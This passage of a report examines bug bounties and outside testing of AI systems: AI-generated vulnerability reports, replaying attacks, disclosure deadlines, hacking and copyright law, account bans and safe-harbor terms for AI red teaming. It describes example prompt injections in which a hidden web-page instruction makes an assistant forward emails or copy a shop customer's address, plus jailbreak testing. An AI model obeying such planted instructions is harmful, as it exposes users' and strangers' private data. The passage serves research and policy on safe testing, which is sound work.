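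Programs have usually told finders to stop as soon as they have some evidence, so that they don't reach customer data. Demanding better proof also conflicts with that rule. Sophos argues that companies will have to let trusted researchers go further under controlled conditions. A newcomer would then have to either submit weaker evidence than the vendor wants or take more legal risk than a trusted researcher does.

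Automated replay is probably the most promising remedy. The vendor runs the submitted attack on a clean copy of the product to see whether it works before a person reads the report. If this costs $2 per report, removes 90% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones, then about 14 of 100 reports would reach the staff when 5 of the 100 are valid. The cost of finding each valid report would fall from $2,000 to about $342.

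Replaying an attack is harder with AI systems because the same attack may not work every time. The hidden instruction that made an assistant forward its user's email worked in 70% of attempts, so a vendor that replayed it once would wrongly reject the report three times in ten. If the vendor replayed it five times and accepted the report after any success, it would wrongly reject it only about once in 400. Checking a report of biased loan advice would take hundreds of runs and a rule for comparing them, which few vendors are likely to have ready.

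Sophos also suggests planting fake flaws that should never turn up in real research, so that a report of one exposes a careless or dishonest sender. The idea began partly as a joke. Bugcrowd has tightened its limits on how fast people can submit reports, and it permanently bans accounts that mass-produce them.

### How a deposit would work

With a refundable deposit, the finder pays a small sum with each report and gets it back if the report is valid. If p is the chance that she is right, R the reward and D the deposit, a report is worth

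p × R − (1 − p) × D

on average, before the cost of writing it. With a $500 reward and a $20 deposit, someone with a 2% chance of being right loses about $10 per report. Someone with an 80% chance gains $396, only $4 less than without the deposit.

The break-even chance is D/(R + D), or just under 4% in this example, and it falls as the reward rises. If the reward is $5,000 and the deposit is still $20, the person with a 2% chance gains about $80 per report on average and will keep sending them. The vendor would have to raise the deposit to $200 to bring the break-even chance back to its earlier level. That is 20 hours' pay for someone who would otherwise earn $10 an hour, and it is tied up until the vendor decides.

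A deposit also deters only people who know they are probably wrong. Stenberg presumed that AI had misled some of the people who sent curl poor reports. A person who believes a chatbot's claim may think his report has an 80% chance of being valid when the real chance is 2%. He will pay the $20, lose it and perhaps be more careful next time, but the vendor still has to check the first report. If the check costs $100, the deposit covers only a fifth of it.

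Deposits would also require finders to trust the vendor. Some hunters in Akgul's study already suspected programs of calling reports duplicates or downgrading bugs to save money, and a vendor that kept deposits would have one more reason to reject a report. The vendor could address that suspicion by giving forfeited deposits to charity, and it should refund deposits on duplicates.

Stenberg considered charging a small fee for each report to curl but decided it was better to end the rewards. International payments are complicated, and refunds and disputes would create more work for the team. A fee would also deter some people with real findings. He didn't rule out charging later. A deposit would suit curl even less now that it pays no rewards, because someone with an 80% chance of being right would lose $4 on average by reporting a flaw.

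### The real flaws that AI finds

Vendors that blocked all machine-written reports would lose some useful ones. Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, relays that even before the improvement in March, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

Anthropic's search of open-source software is much larger. By November 2, 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in a year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2% as real. At that rate, if each check cost $100, each valid finding would cost about $106. Invalid findings are no longer the main difficulty here, but Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report. It sent maintainers 1,862 findings after such a review and another 3,225 without one, some at the maintainers' request.

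These totals cover what Anthropic itself reported to open-source projects, not what the partners in Project Glasswing have found. Glasswing gives selected organizations access to Mythos, Anthropic's model for security work. At first, these organizations had to keep their findings inside the program. Since May 2026 they have been free to share them with outsiders (Quartz, 2026), but they don't have to.

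The 94.2% figure also needs some care, because the security firms counted a finding as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it. Curl's experience shows how much this matters. In late October the project enrolled in Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches important open-source code, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The curl team's verdicts, which Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, lists, were very different from the label on the email:

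| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw it warned of | 1 |

Of the findings, 91% were real problems, close to the security firms' figure, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The validity rate therefore depends on what a program counts, and curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. Many AI systems combine options that nobody would use together and report the strange result as a security hole. Stenberg thought the 45 reports were high in quality but labeled far too many problems as vulnerabilities, and that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

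But the same service had also led to the discovery of one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in years. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the scanner to find and report a flaw in code that people had examined for decades. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a victim's machine during an upload. The team rated it high rather than critical because an attack would have been very difficult, but still shortened the release cycle by two weeks to ship the fix. If curl had blocked all machine-made findings, it would have avoided dozens of trivial reports but missed this flaw.

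### Rediscovery and shorter deadlines

When many people run similar models on the same code, they tend to find the same flaws. Stenberg assumed that if curl had not asked Anthropic for a scan, others would have separately found and reported the problems it uncovered. He also noticed that as soon as curl announces a vulnerability, people use their models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code.

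This weakens the case for giving vendors a long time to fix a flaw in secret. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone else will find the flaw, the chance that someone else finds it is about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30 days. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the figures are 9% and 3%, and a long deadline does much less harm. Nobody has published a reliable daily rate for flaws in general, but the rate has very probably risen.

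Anthropic gave this as a reason for cutting its own deadlines. Disclosure rules had assumed that fixes would take human effort and that others were unlikely to find the same flaw, and Anthropic thinks neither still holds, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, is shortening its deadlines as well:

| Team and starting date | High and critical flaws | Other flaws |
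|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Anthropic, January 1, 2027 | 30 days | 45 days |
| Project Zero, at present | 90 days | 90 days |
| Project Zero, February 2, 2027 | 60 days | 60 days |
| Project Zero, January 3, 2028 | 30 days | 30 days |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to treat serious flaws differently. Project Zero argues that attackers are no more likely to discover a serious flaw than a minor one, so it uses one deadline for both. That may be true, but a serious flaw does more harm once an attacker discovers it, which is a good reason for Anthropic to want those flaws fixed first.

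These deadlines apply to flaws that Anthropic and Project Zero report to others, not to reports outsiders send to Anthropic's or Google's bounties. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress, and cuts the deadline to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic also tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings.

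Even with the extension, small projects may struggle. Curl normally releases about every eight weeks. A serious flaw reported just after one release could become public on day 30, or day 44 with the extension, but the next release would come around day 56. The team would have to rush a release or leave users exposed. A deadline puts useful pressure on a vendor that is ignoring a flaw, but it doesn't give three tired volunteers more time to fix one.

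The longer a vendor with a bounty takes to fix a flaw, the more duplicate reports it has to check. If others find an open flaw at a rate of 1% a day and all of them report it, a flaw that stays open for 180 days brings in 1.8 duplicates on average, compared with 0.3 for one fixed in 30 days. Hiring someone to fix flaws faster could therefore reduce the triage queue as well as the risk.

### What this does to human finders

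Rediscovery raises d, the chance that a report is a duplicate, but AI tools also cut the hours a search takes. In the earlier example, a finder spent 20 hours on a project with a $5,000 reward and lost $370 on average. If d rises from 30% to 60% and she still spends 20 hours, she loses $640 on average. If AI tools cut the project to two hours, she gains $260 on average, even with d at 60%. Professionals therefore have a strong reason to use the same tools as everyone else, which makes duplicates more common.

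Skilled people can still get much more out of these tools than beginners. Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd told Sophos that hackers often find one way around a product's access controls themselves, then use AI to try it across all of a customer's systems. Flaws that once took years to find in a program can now surface within days.

A report's value to the vendor depends on how long the flaw would otherwise have stayed open. If an open flaw costs the vendor $100 a day in expected harm, a report that arrives a year before the vendor's staff would have found the flaw saves $36,500. If the vendor's scanner would have found it in a month, the report saves $3,000. Sophos points out that vendors of closed software can run AI on their full source code, while outsiders cannot. Such a vendor might reasonably pay less for flaws that a scanner can find and more for those it tends to miss. OpenAI, however,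 raised its security rewards across most severity levels in November 2026.

Scanners are likely to miss flaws that depend on how people use a product. Stenberg observed that AI tends to find bugs no user has ever run into, whereas users report something that went wrong for them. An ordinary user's report is evidence that a flaw affects someone, which a machine-made finding often lacks. Ordinary users are also the most likely to be turned away by reputation gates and proof requirements. GitHub's allowance of four initial submissions gives them some chance to report, but few would pay a $20 deposit to do so.

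## The laws and contracts that put a finder at risk

A finder risks legal trouble or the loss of her account, which is L in the expected-value model. The size of that risk depends mostly on whose account she uses when testing, whose data she reaches and what the model produces. Most of the relevant laws predate chatbots, so lawyers often have to reason from cases about ordinary websites.

### Computer crime law in the US and the UK

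The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It applies to people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by going beyond the access they have. Federal prosecutors can bring charges, and a first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the person acted for private financial gain. A prosecutor might argue that hoping for a bounty counts as such gain. A company can also sue if the access cost it at least $5,000 within a year. Fifty hours of investigation by its engineers, at $100 an hour, would reach that threshold.

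For years, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's rules was enough to violate the CFAA. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. Their plan resembled the earlier loan test, in which a finder submitted 400 invented applications to a chatbot. A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that violating such terms would not be a crime under the CFAA, but other courts don't have to follow that ruling.

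The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had used his own login to look up a license plate in exchange for money. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open in a footnote whether contracts and policies can close the gate or only technical barriers can. A developer could still argue that its terms close part of a service to testers, though the ruling makes that argument harder.

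A ban weakens the finder's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's site after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses. A finder who opens a new account after a ban may face the same argument, particularly if the developer has told her in writing to stay away.

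The CFAA covers intentional damage separately, so a valid login doesn't protect someone who causes it. A finder who gets an agent to delete a stranger's files could be liable even if she was allowed to use the agent.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in some ways. Under section 1, it is a crime to make a computer perform any function in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized, even if the person obtains nothing and causes no loss. The maximum sentence is two years, or ten if the person intends to impair a computer or is reckless about whether they do. The Act creates crimes rather than grounds for a civil suit, so a company that wants to use it would normally go to the police.

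In December 2025 the Act still had no defense for good-faith research, though the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government intended to create one. Without one, a finder's good motives may persuade prosecutors not to charge her, but they don't make unauthorized access legal.

### Copyright law and the refused exemption

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, bans most circumvention, or getting around the technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of financial loss. If every jailbreak prompt counted as an act, a test with 300 prompts could cost a finder between $60,000 and $750,000. Willful violations for financial gain can also be crimes.

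Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covered good-faith security research, but AI researchers worried that it did not cover tests for bias or toxic content. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to cover research into bias in generative AI models.

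According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and OpenPolicy supported Weiss and asked for the exemption to also cover other harmful outputs. A group of academics joined them, and the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research. The opponents were an association of app developers, the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition representing creative industries.

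The opponents thought the proposal was too broad. The disc organizations worried that it would cover any player or television with an AI feature, and the app developers wanted policymakers to settle the questions about AI first. The creative coalition also argued that terms of service, rather than copyright law, were stopping the research. Its lawyer told the hearing that an exemption couldn't help any project stopped by fear of breaking those terms, because the Copyright Office has no power to protect researchers from contract claims.

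Register Shira Perlmutter largely agreed with that last point and recommended refusing the exemption. She examined three barriers that researchers had described:

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why section 1201 did not seem to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | Opening a new account or borrowing a colleague's | They enter valid credentials, which most trial courts have not treated as circumvention |
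| Rate limit (a cap on how fast a user can send requests) | Spacing out automated requests or changing internet addresses | A rate limit requires users to hold back, not to supply something to gain access |
| Safeguards against harmful output | Writing jailbreak prompts | Countless other prompts pass the safeguards, and the system handles a jailbreak like any other prompt |

OpenAI's own documentation taught users how to space out requests, so it was hard to describe that technique as breaking in. Perlmutter noted, however, that section 1201 could apply to hacking a login system.

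Perlmutter did not consider the research harmful. If researchers were copying protected work at all, she thought all four factors that courts use to judge fair use would favor them. She objected that removing a ban that didn't apply would leave the real obstacles in place. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that her recommendation differed from that of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions.

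The supporters got part of what they wanted. The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office to confirm that common testing methods don't violate section 1201. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Geiger and Chopra argue that a finder threatened with legal action over a jailbreak prompt may now have grounds to call the threat baseless. The Office's view protects finders less than an exemption would, because a court could still disagree with it. Geiger and Chopra also point out that someone who breaks encryption or digital copy protection to study bias probably still violates the law, whereas a security researcher may have an exemption.

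The U.S. Copyright Office is now working on the exemptions that will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will need new evidence. The exemption for security research should therefore continue. The Office has sorted the contested renewal and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its overview gives the subject of only one, software repair, so it is unclear whether any of the others concerns AI research. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22.

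If AI researchers try again, they will need better evidence than in 2024. A useful example would be a test that requires breaking encryption on a device the researcher owns, because the obstacle would then be section 1201 rather than a company's control over its website. The 2024 record had no such example. It included research on models that people can download and run, but nobody showed that section 1201 had hindered that work.

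### Terms of service and account bans

A jailbreak can violate a contract even if it breaks no law. Developers' terms of service require customers to follow usage policies that list forbidden uses. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a developer can respond to a violation by suing for breach of contract or closing the account. They reviewed seven developers and found that none fully protected outside testers.

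Suing a finder for breach of contract would usually be a poor use of a developer's money, because the developer would normally have to prove its losses, and a few hundred unwanted answers cost very little. A ban costs almost nothing, takes effect at once and doesn't require a judge. The finder loses her account, perhaps along with any saved work and prepaid credit. The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that some bans also cover a user's email address, IP address and credit card, which makes it difficult for her to return.

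The account may be worth much more to a researcher than the project that put it at risk. Someone who studies medical advice and school essays with the same model could lose both projects because of one jailbreak test. Most leading chatbots require a login and their answers aren't public, so a researcher without an account can't study what they tell other people. This gives the developer more control over its critics than a search engine or social network has.

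Some researchers avoid the problem by testing models they can download, because the developer can't cut off a copy already running on a university's computers. But they learn little from these tests about how another company's closed product will behave, even one that millions of people use.

### Other people's data and illegal images

Privacy law adds to the risk when a test reveals information about real people. In the US, someone who breaks into an email or messaging service and obtains stored messages can violate the Stored Communications Act, and both the provider and the affected users can sue. European data protection law can apply to a finder who copies strangers' chats, and those people can seek compensation or complain to a regulator.

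A finder can avoid most of this by using two accounts of her own and filling them with invented messages. That precaution doesn't help with tests for memorization, which can make a model repeat names, phone numbers or private messages from its training data. The finder can't know what the model will reveal until it does. She can reduce the risk by stopping after a few examples and not keeping the details, though this leaves her with less evidence.

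Child sexual abuse material creates the most serious risk. A tester might check whether an image generator refuses sexual requests and receive an image that is illegal to possess. Longpre and colleagues call this a strict-liability case, meaning that good intentions are no excuse, although US federal law requires prosecutors to prove that a person knowingly possessed the material. The law has no general exception for research, and it covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child. Possession can carry ten years in prison or more.

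Federal law provides a narrow defense for someone who has fewer than three images of child sexual abuse material and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement, without showing them to anyone else. A systematic test could easily produce three or more. Careful finders usually save a model's output and attach it to their bug report, but saving this material creates evidence of possession, and attaching it may count as distribution. Child safety experts raised this danger with the designers of FLARE-AI, who compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only the AI Incident Database gave finders guidance on such material.

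### Three tests and their legal risks

In the pirate test, a finder uses her own account to get a chatbot to swear. In the garden furniture test, she hides an instruction on her own web page that gets an assistant logged in to her test account to send invented emails to another address she controls.

Suppose she then changes the instruction on the garden furniture page. The assistant now visits a real furniture shop's website, changes a digit in the URL of an order page and copies a customer's name and home address. The shop has never agreed to testing.

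| Source of risk | Jailbreak on her own account | Injection against her own test account | Injection that reaches the shop's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Low after *Van Buren* | Low | High |
| Computer Misuse Act | Low, though the terms leave some doubt | Low, though the terms leave some doubt | High |
| Section 1201 | Low, on the Copyright Office's reading | Low, on the same reasoning | Unclear; higher if the attack breaks a login system or encryption |
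| Terms of service | Ban possible | Ban possible | Ban possible, and the shop may have a claim |
| Privacy law | Low unless the model reveals real people's data | Low with invented emails | High |
| Illegal images | Low for swearing; serious in tests of image generators | Low | Low |

These ratings are rough judgments, since courts have decided few cases like these. The AI developer's permission would greatly reduce the risk in the first two tests, but the developer can't authorize anyone to enter the shop's server. A finder who reads only the developer's rules could therefore wrongly think she is safe.

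She might argue that the assistant, not she, opened the order page, but this is unlikely to help her much if she wrote the instruction to get the data. The UK wording fits her situation especially well, because she made one computer perform a function in order to reach data on another. In the US, a June 2026 executive order calls for enforcing existing laws, including the CFAA, against people who use AI to access computers illegally, and it mentions AI agents. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the order creates no new crime but may lead to more prosecutions.

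The second test can accidentally become something like the third. If the garden furniture page is public, a stranger's assistant might read it and forward the stranger's real emails to her. The finder didn't intend that, which should matter in a criminal case, but she would still hold someone else's private messages. She could remove most of the danger by putting the page behind a password and building a copy of the shop on her own server. The copy might take her another few hours, and the vendor might find the result less convincing than an attack on a real shop.

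### How often anyone takes action

Finders have faced legal threats for decades, including from organizations that had asked for their help. In 2000 a music industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, offered up to $10,000 to people who could break its copy protection. Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues broke several of the technologies and gave up the prize so they could publish. In April 2001 they withdrew a conference paper after receiving a letter that warned of liability under the DMCA. The recording industry later said it had never meant to sue, and the researchers presented their work that August.

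In 2017 the drone maker DJI offered Kevin Finisterre $30,000 for reporting a security problem. *Why I Walked Away From $30,000 of DJI Bounty Money* explains that he refused it after the company sent him a letter raising the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and offered a contract that he thought gave him too little protection. In 2021 a reporter in Missouri found that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers. His newspaper told the state and waited for a fix before publishing, but the governor called him a hacker and threatened prosecution. Four months later, a local prosecutor declined to bring charges.

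None of these three lost in court, but Felten's group lost months, Finisterre gave up $30,000 and the reporter spent four months under suspicion. In 2024, however, a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he found in a company's software to look at its database, even though he had reported the exposure. An appeals court upheld the conviction.

We can't tell from such cases how common legal action is, because nobody knows how many finders reported similar flaws without trouble or how many were threatened and kept quiet. Dramatic cases also attract more attention than reports that were received with thanks.

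Account bans are the best-documented sanction against people who find flaws in AI systems. In late 2023, Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him after he published his results, and also banned a second account. Longpre and Kapoor's paper, which Southen co-authored, cites the case as an example of a suspension without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. A single case doesn't show how often such suspensions happen.

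Lawsuits against AI testers seem much rarer. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) lists legal risks in detail but doesn't cite an AI developer that sued a safety researcher. Its closest example comes from a copyright suit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI. In its defense, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. A researcher with no plans to sue is in a different position, though she may still notice that a developer was willing to describe unwelcome prompting as hacking.

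GitHub received more Section 1201 claims about circumvention in 2025 than in any earlier year of its transparency reporting, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). GitHub attributes this partly to a few very large takedowns. The figures cover code that people post on GitHub, so they are weak evidence of the risk to someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot.

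### How much finders fear it

Finders' fear of legal action is easier to document than the action itself. In 2016 a working group convened by NTIA surveyed security researchers for *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. Sixty percent said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor to disclose a flaw, but 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. Many evidently worried about legal action and reported flaws anyway, perhaps by choosing vendors they trusted. The bug hunters in Akgul's later study gave similarly mixed answers.

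There is less evidence about AI researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors describe people who wait for someone else to test a system first, share findings only with close contacts or choose milder tests. For example, a researcher might study text because offensive images seem more likely to provoke the company. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for better protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed their open letter in March 2024, which shows concern but not how many projects people abandoned.

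According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, one of the two reasons for the Copyright Office's refusal was that it saw too little evidence that section 1201 was hindering research. The researchers had told the Office that the risk of losing an account might be enough by itself to deter them. This supported their claim that research was suffering but weakened their claim that copyright law was the cause.

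The preference for downloadable models is better evidence, because it shows what researchers do, not only what they fear. Longpre and Kapoor's paper reports that outside testing is concentrated on Meta's open models, partly because nobody can ban the tester. But researchers can also examine how these models work inside, and the developer can't change the model halfway through an experiment. Some researchers would presumably use open models even if no company banned anyone.

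A small risk can deter people if they overestimate it. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of a $50,000 legal bill was enough to make the $10,000 project not worthwhile. If the real chance is 0.1%, the risk costs the finder only $50 on average and the project is still worthwhile. But if she believes the chance is 1%, she will stay away, and the vendor will not get her report even though it would almost certainly not have sued her.

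Lawsuits may also be rare because the threat of being sued deters people from running the tests most likely to provoke a company. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask a broad sample of potential finders, including people who have never joined a bounty program, which projects they dropped and why. They would also need developers to publish how many testers they had suspended and how many of those had appealed successfully.

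The fear probably affects some groups much more than others. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) responds to the objection that academics already publish plenty of AI safety research by arguing that much of it comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they test. A professor who can call someone at the developer may get a mistaken ban reversed in a day, while a student at a less prominent university may have no one to call and no lawyer to ask.

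### Why companies keep the power to act

Developers can reasonably refuse to give up bans and lawsuits entirely. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with a weapon may send exactly the same prompts as someone who wants the weapon. If claiming to be a researcher protected people from bans, malicious users would do so too.

Suppose 10,000 accounts send prompts like these in a month and 100 of them belong to researchers. If the developer bans every account, only 1% of its bans are mistaken, which its safety team may consider a good result, but it has also banned every researcher. The safety team and the researchers can therefore both describe the policy accurately and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

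Companies also have legal reasons for caution, since a broad promise might make it harder to act against someone who steals data and later calls it research. Meta's terms for security researchers, for example, reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a finder had acted in good faith. That protects Meta from people who abuse its promise, but a finder can't be sure of protection until after she has done the test. According to Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, many company legal teams are risk-averse, and several companies told them they would not change their policies unless the government forced them to.

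Companies may also ban people to avoid embarrassment, since a jailbreak can produce bad publicity or evidence for a lawsuit. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company banned someone to prevent harm or to avoid criticism, especially if it gives no explanation. Klyman and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to separate researchers from malicious users, but suggest that credible outside reviewers could help by vetting researchers before a test or examining a suspension afterward. In the example with 10,000 accounts, if all 100 banned researchers appealed but only 100 of the other users did, the reviewers would have 200 cases to examine instead of 10,000.

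## Promises not to sue or ban, and laws that protect finders

A company can promise in advance not to use some of its power to punish finders. Such a promise lowers L in the expected-value model without changing what the company pays. Its value depends on the wording, especially on whether the company can decide, after reading a report, that the promise never applied.

### The clauses of a safe harbor

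HackerOne (2022) launched its *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* that November as a standard text, so that companies wouldn't each have to write their own. The statement takes up less than a page, and each clause deals with a different legal risk.

The most important clause authorizes good-faith security research. The main hacking laws in the US and the UK punish unauthorized access, so permission from the system's owner removes a central part of the case against the finder.

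A company's permission has to come before the test. In 2016 two hackers copied data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. A jury later convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), an appeals court rejected his argument that Uber had authorized the access after the fact. A finder who relies on published terms is therefore safer than one who seeks permission after testing.

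In the next clause, the company waives any part of its terms of service or usage policy that conflicts with good-faith research. In the clause after that, it promises not to sue or report the finder, even for bypassing technology that protects the products in scope, so the promise covers copyright claims under section 1201.

HackerOne defines good-faith research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to improve security. HackerOne almost certainly doesn't intend to exclude people who are mainly after the reward, though "solely" might do so if read literally. It sells bounties, and its example of bad faith is extortion.

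Finally, if someone else takes legal action against the finder, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith. That could help her in court, but it doesn't cover her legal fees.

GitHub wrote its own terms, and the 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues includes model clauses for AI developers:

| Clause | HackerOne's 2022 text | GitHub | Longpre and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
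| Authorization | Good-faith security research | Research that follows the bounty policy | Good-faith research, including on model behavior |
| Contract | Waives conflicting terms | Waives certain site policies | Waives conflicting terms and usage policies |
| Copyright | No action over products in scope | Waives DMCA claims over products in scope | No DMCA claims over eligible services |
| Who judges good faith | Names nobody | GitHub alone | Not the company alone |
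| If others sue | Makes the finder's good faith known | Same, but no legal defense or compensation | Makes the finder's good faith known |
| Account bans | No explicit promise | No explicit promise | Reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts |

GitHub's terms give finders more protection when a report affects another company. GitHub won't pass on the finder's name without her written permission, and it won't share the technical content until the other company promises in writing not to take legal action over the report. GitHub warns that a court could still order it to hand over information.

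A safe harbor can also exclude some methods. IBM doesn't authorize tests that overload a system, trick staff or extract data. A finder who wants to show that an assistant leaks email would need to ask whether invented messages in her own test account count as data.

### Who decides what good faith means

GitHub reserves the sole right to decide whether a finder broke its rules accidentally or in good faith, though it counts in her favor if she asked first. HackerOne argues against this in its guidance to companies. It says that if the two sides disagree, they should look to common research practice, and that a company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively. These principles are in the guidance but not in the short statement that companies adopt, so a finder might have to persuade a court that they apply to her.

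The credibility of a vendor's promise not to sue can decide whether a project is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $10,000 project lost $240 on average because of $500 in expected legal costs. Suppose 60% of those costs come from the vendor and the rest from prosecutors and third parties. A fully credible promise cuts the expected costs to $200, and the project gains $60 on average. If the finder thinks the vendor is only 50% likely to keep its promise, the expected costs fall to $350 and the project still loses $90.

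### HackerOne's text for AI research

The 2022 text covers security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for bias or gets it to break its own rules. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a second text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which covers tests of a model's behavior, including tests for unintended outputs and ways around its safeguards. Companies that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if others take legal action against them. The commitments HackerOne announced do not include a promise not to ban researchers' accounts.

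Adopting the text doesn't change a program's scope, so a company could protect the finder who submitted 400 invented loan applications and still pay him nothing. The protection would help an academic who wants to publish and doesn't want the reward, but it would do little to attract professionals.

The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a furniture shop runs its chatbot on another developer's model, the shop can permit tests of its own chatbot but can't waive the developer's rights.

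HackerOne has a commercial interest in the safe harbor text, because it sells AI testing to the customers it offers the text to. It tells them that the safe harbor will lead to better testing, but gave no figures to support that claim when it announced the text. It also suggests that clear authorization can help a company distinguish a finder's access from a data breach that privacy law requires it to report. That argument may be fair when the company gave permission before the access, but Uber's case shows how a company could misuse it.

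New HackerOne programs get the 2022 text by default, while companies have to opt in to the AI text. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but Anthropic may not have adopted the AI text.

### Keeping the account open

A promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from suspending a researcher's account, which is the more common punishment. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check whether each ban was unreasonable. Some researchers lost hundreds of dollars because the companies gave no refunds.

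Their proposal therefore pairs the legal safe harbor with protection for researchers' accounts, which they call a technical safe harbor. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, even if the results could hurt the company. It could do this in two ways.

In the first, universities or nonprofits would vet researchers and give them access to the model. Each organization would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace any misuse to that organization. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Using intermediaries would spare the developer most of the vetting, but the developer could still choose only friendly organizations.

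In the second, researchers would register before they start by submitting a form with their names, affiliations, access keys, timeline and any forbidden topics they plan to test. If the developer's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a matching form and check whether the tests fit the plan. A researcher who lost her account anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within about 30 days.

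One suggested check is whether the account belongs to someone at a recognized academic or research institution. Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney banned, might have failed it, even though he co-authored the proposal. Registration also can't help someone who finds a flaw by accident, for whom a quick appeal would matter more.

Even 30 days is a long wait for a researcher with a deadline. A developer could shorten it by restricting a registered account to the approved tests during the staff review instead of closing the account.

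### What the large AI developers promise

Longpre and colleagues surveyed seven developers in early 2024, and Klyman and colleagues updated some of the findings in a policy brief a year later. Neither the survey nor the brief covered xAI.

| Developer | Early 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, plus academic research on model safety | Bounty terms cover "model issues research" |
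| Anthropic | Security, at its own discretion | Also invites jailbreaks from people it accepts into its program |
| Google | No safe harbor found | Protection for security research by 2025 |
| Meta | Security and some privacy flaws in Llama 2, at its own discretion | No wider protection found in 2025 |
| Cohere | Allowed attacks on its models if testers reported harmful outputs | Same in 2025, without an explicit legal promise |
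| Inflection, Midjourney | None found | Not updated individually |

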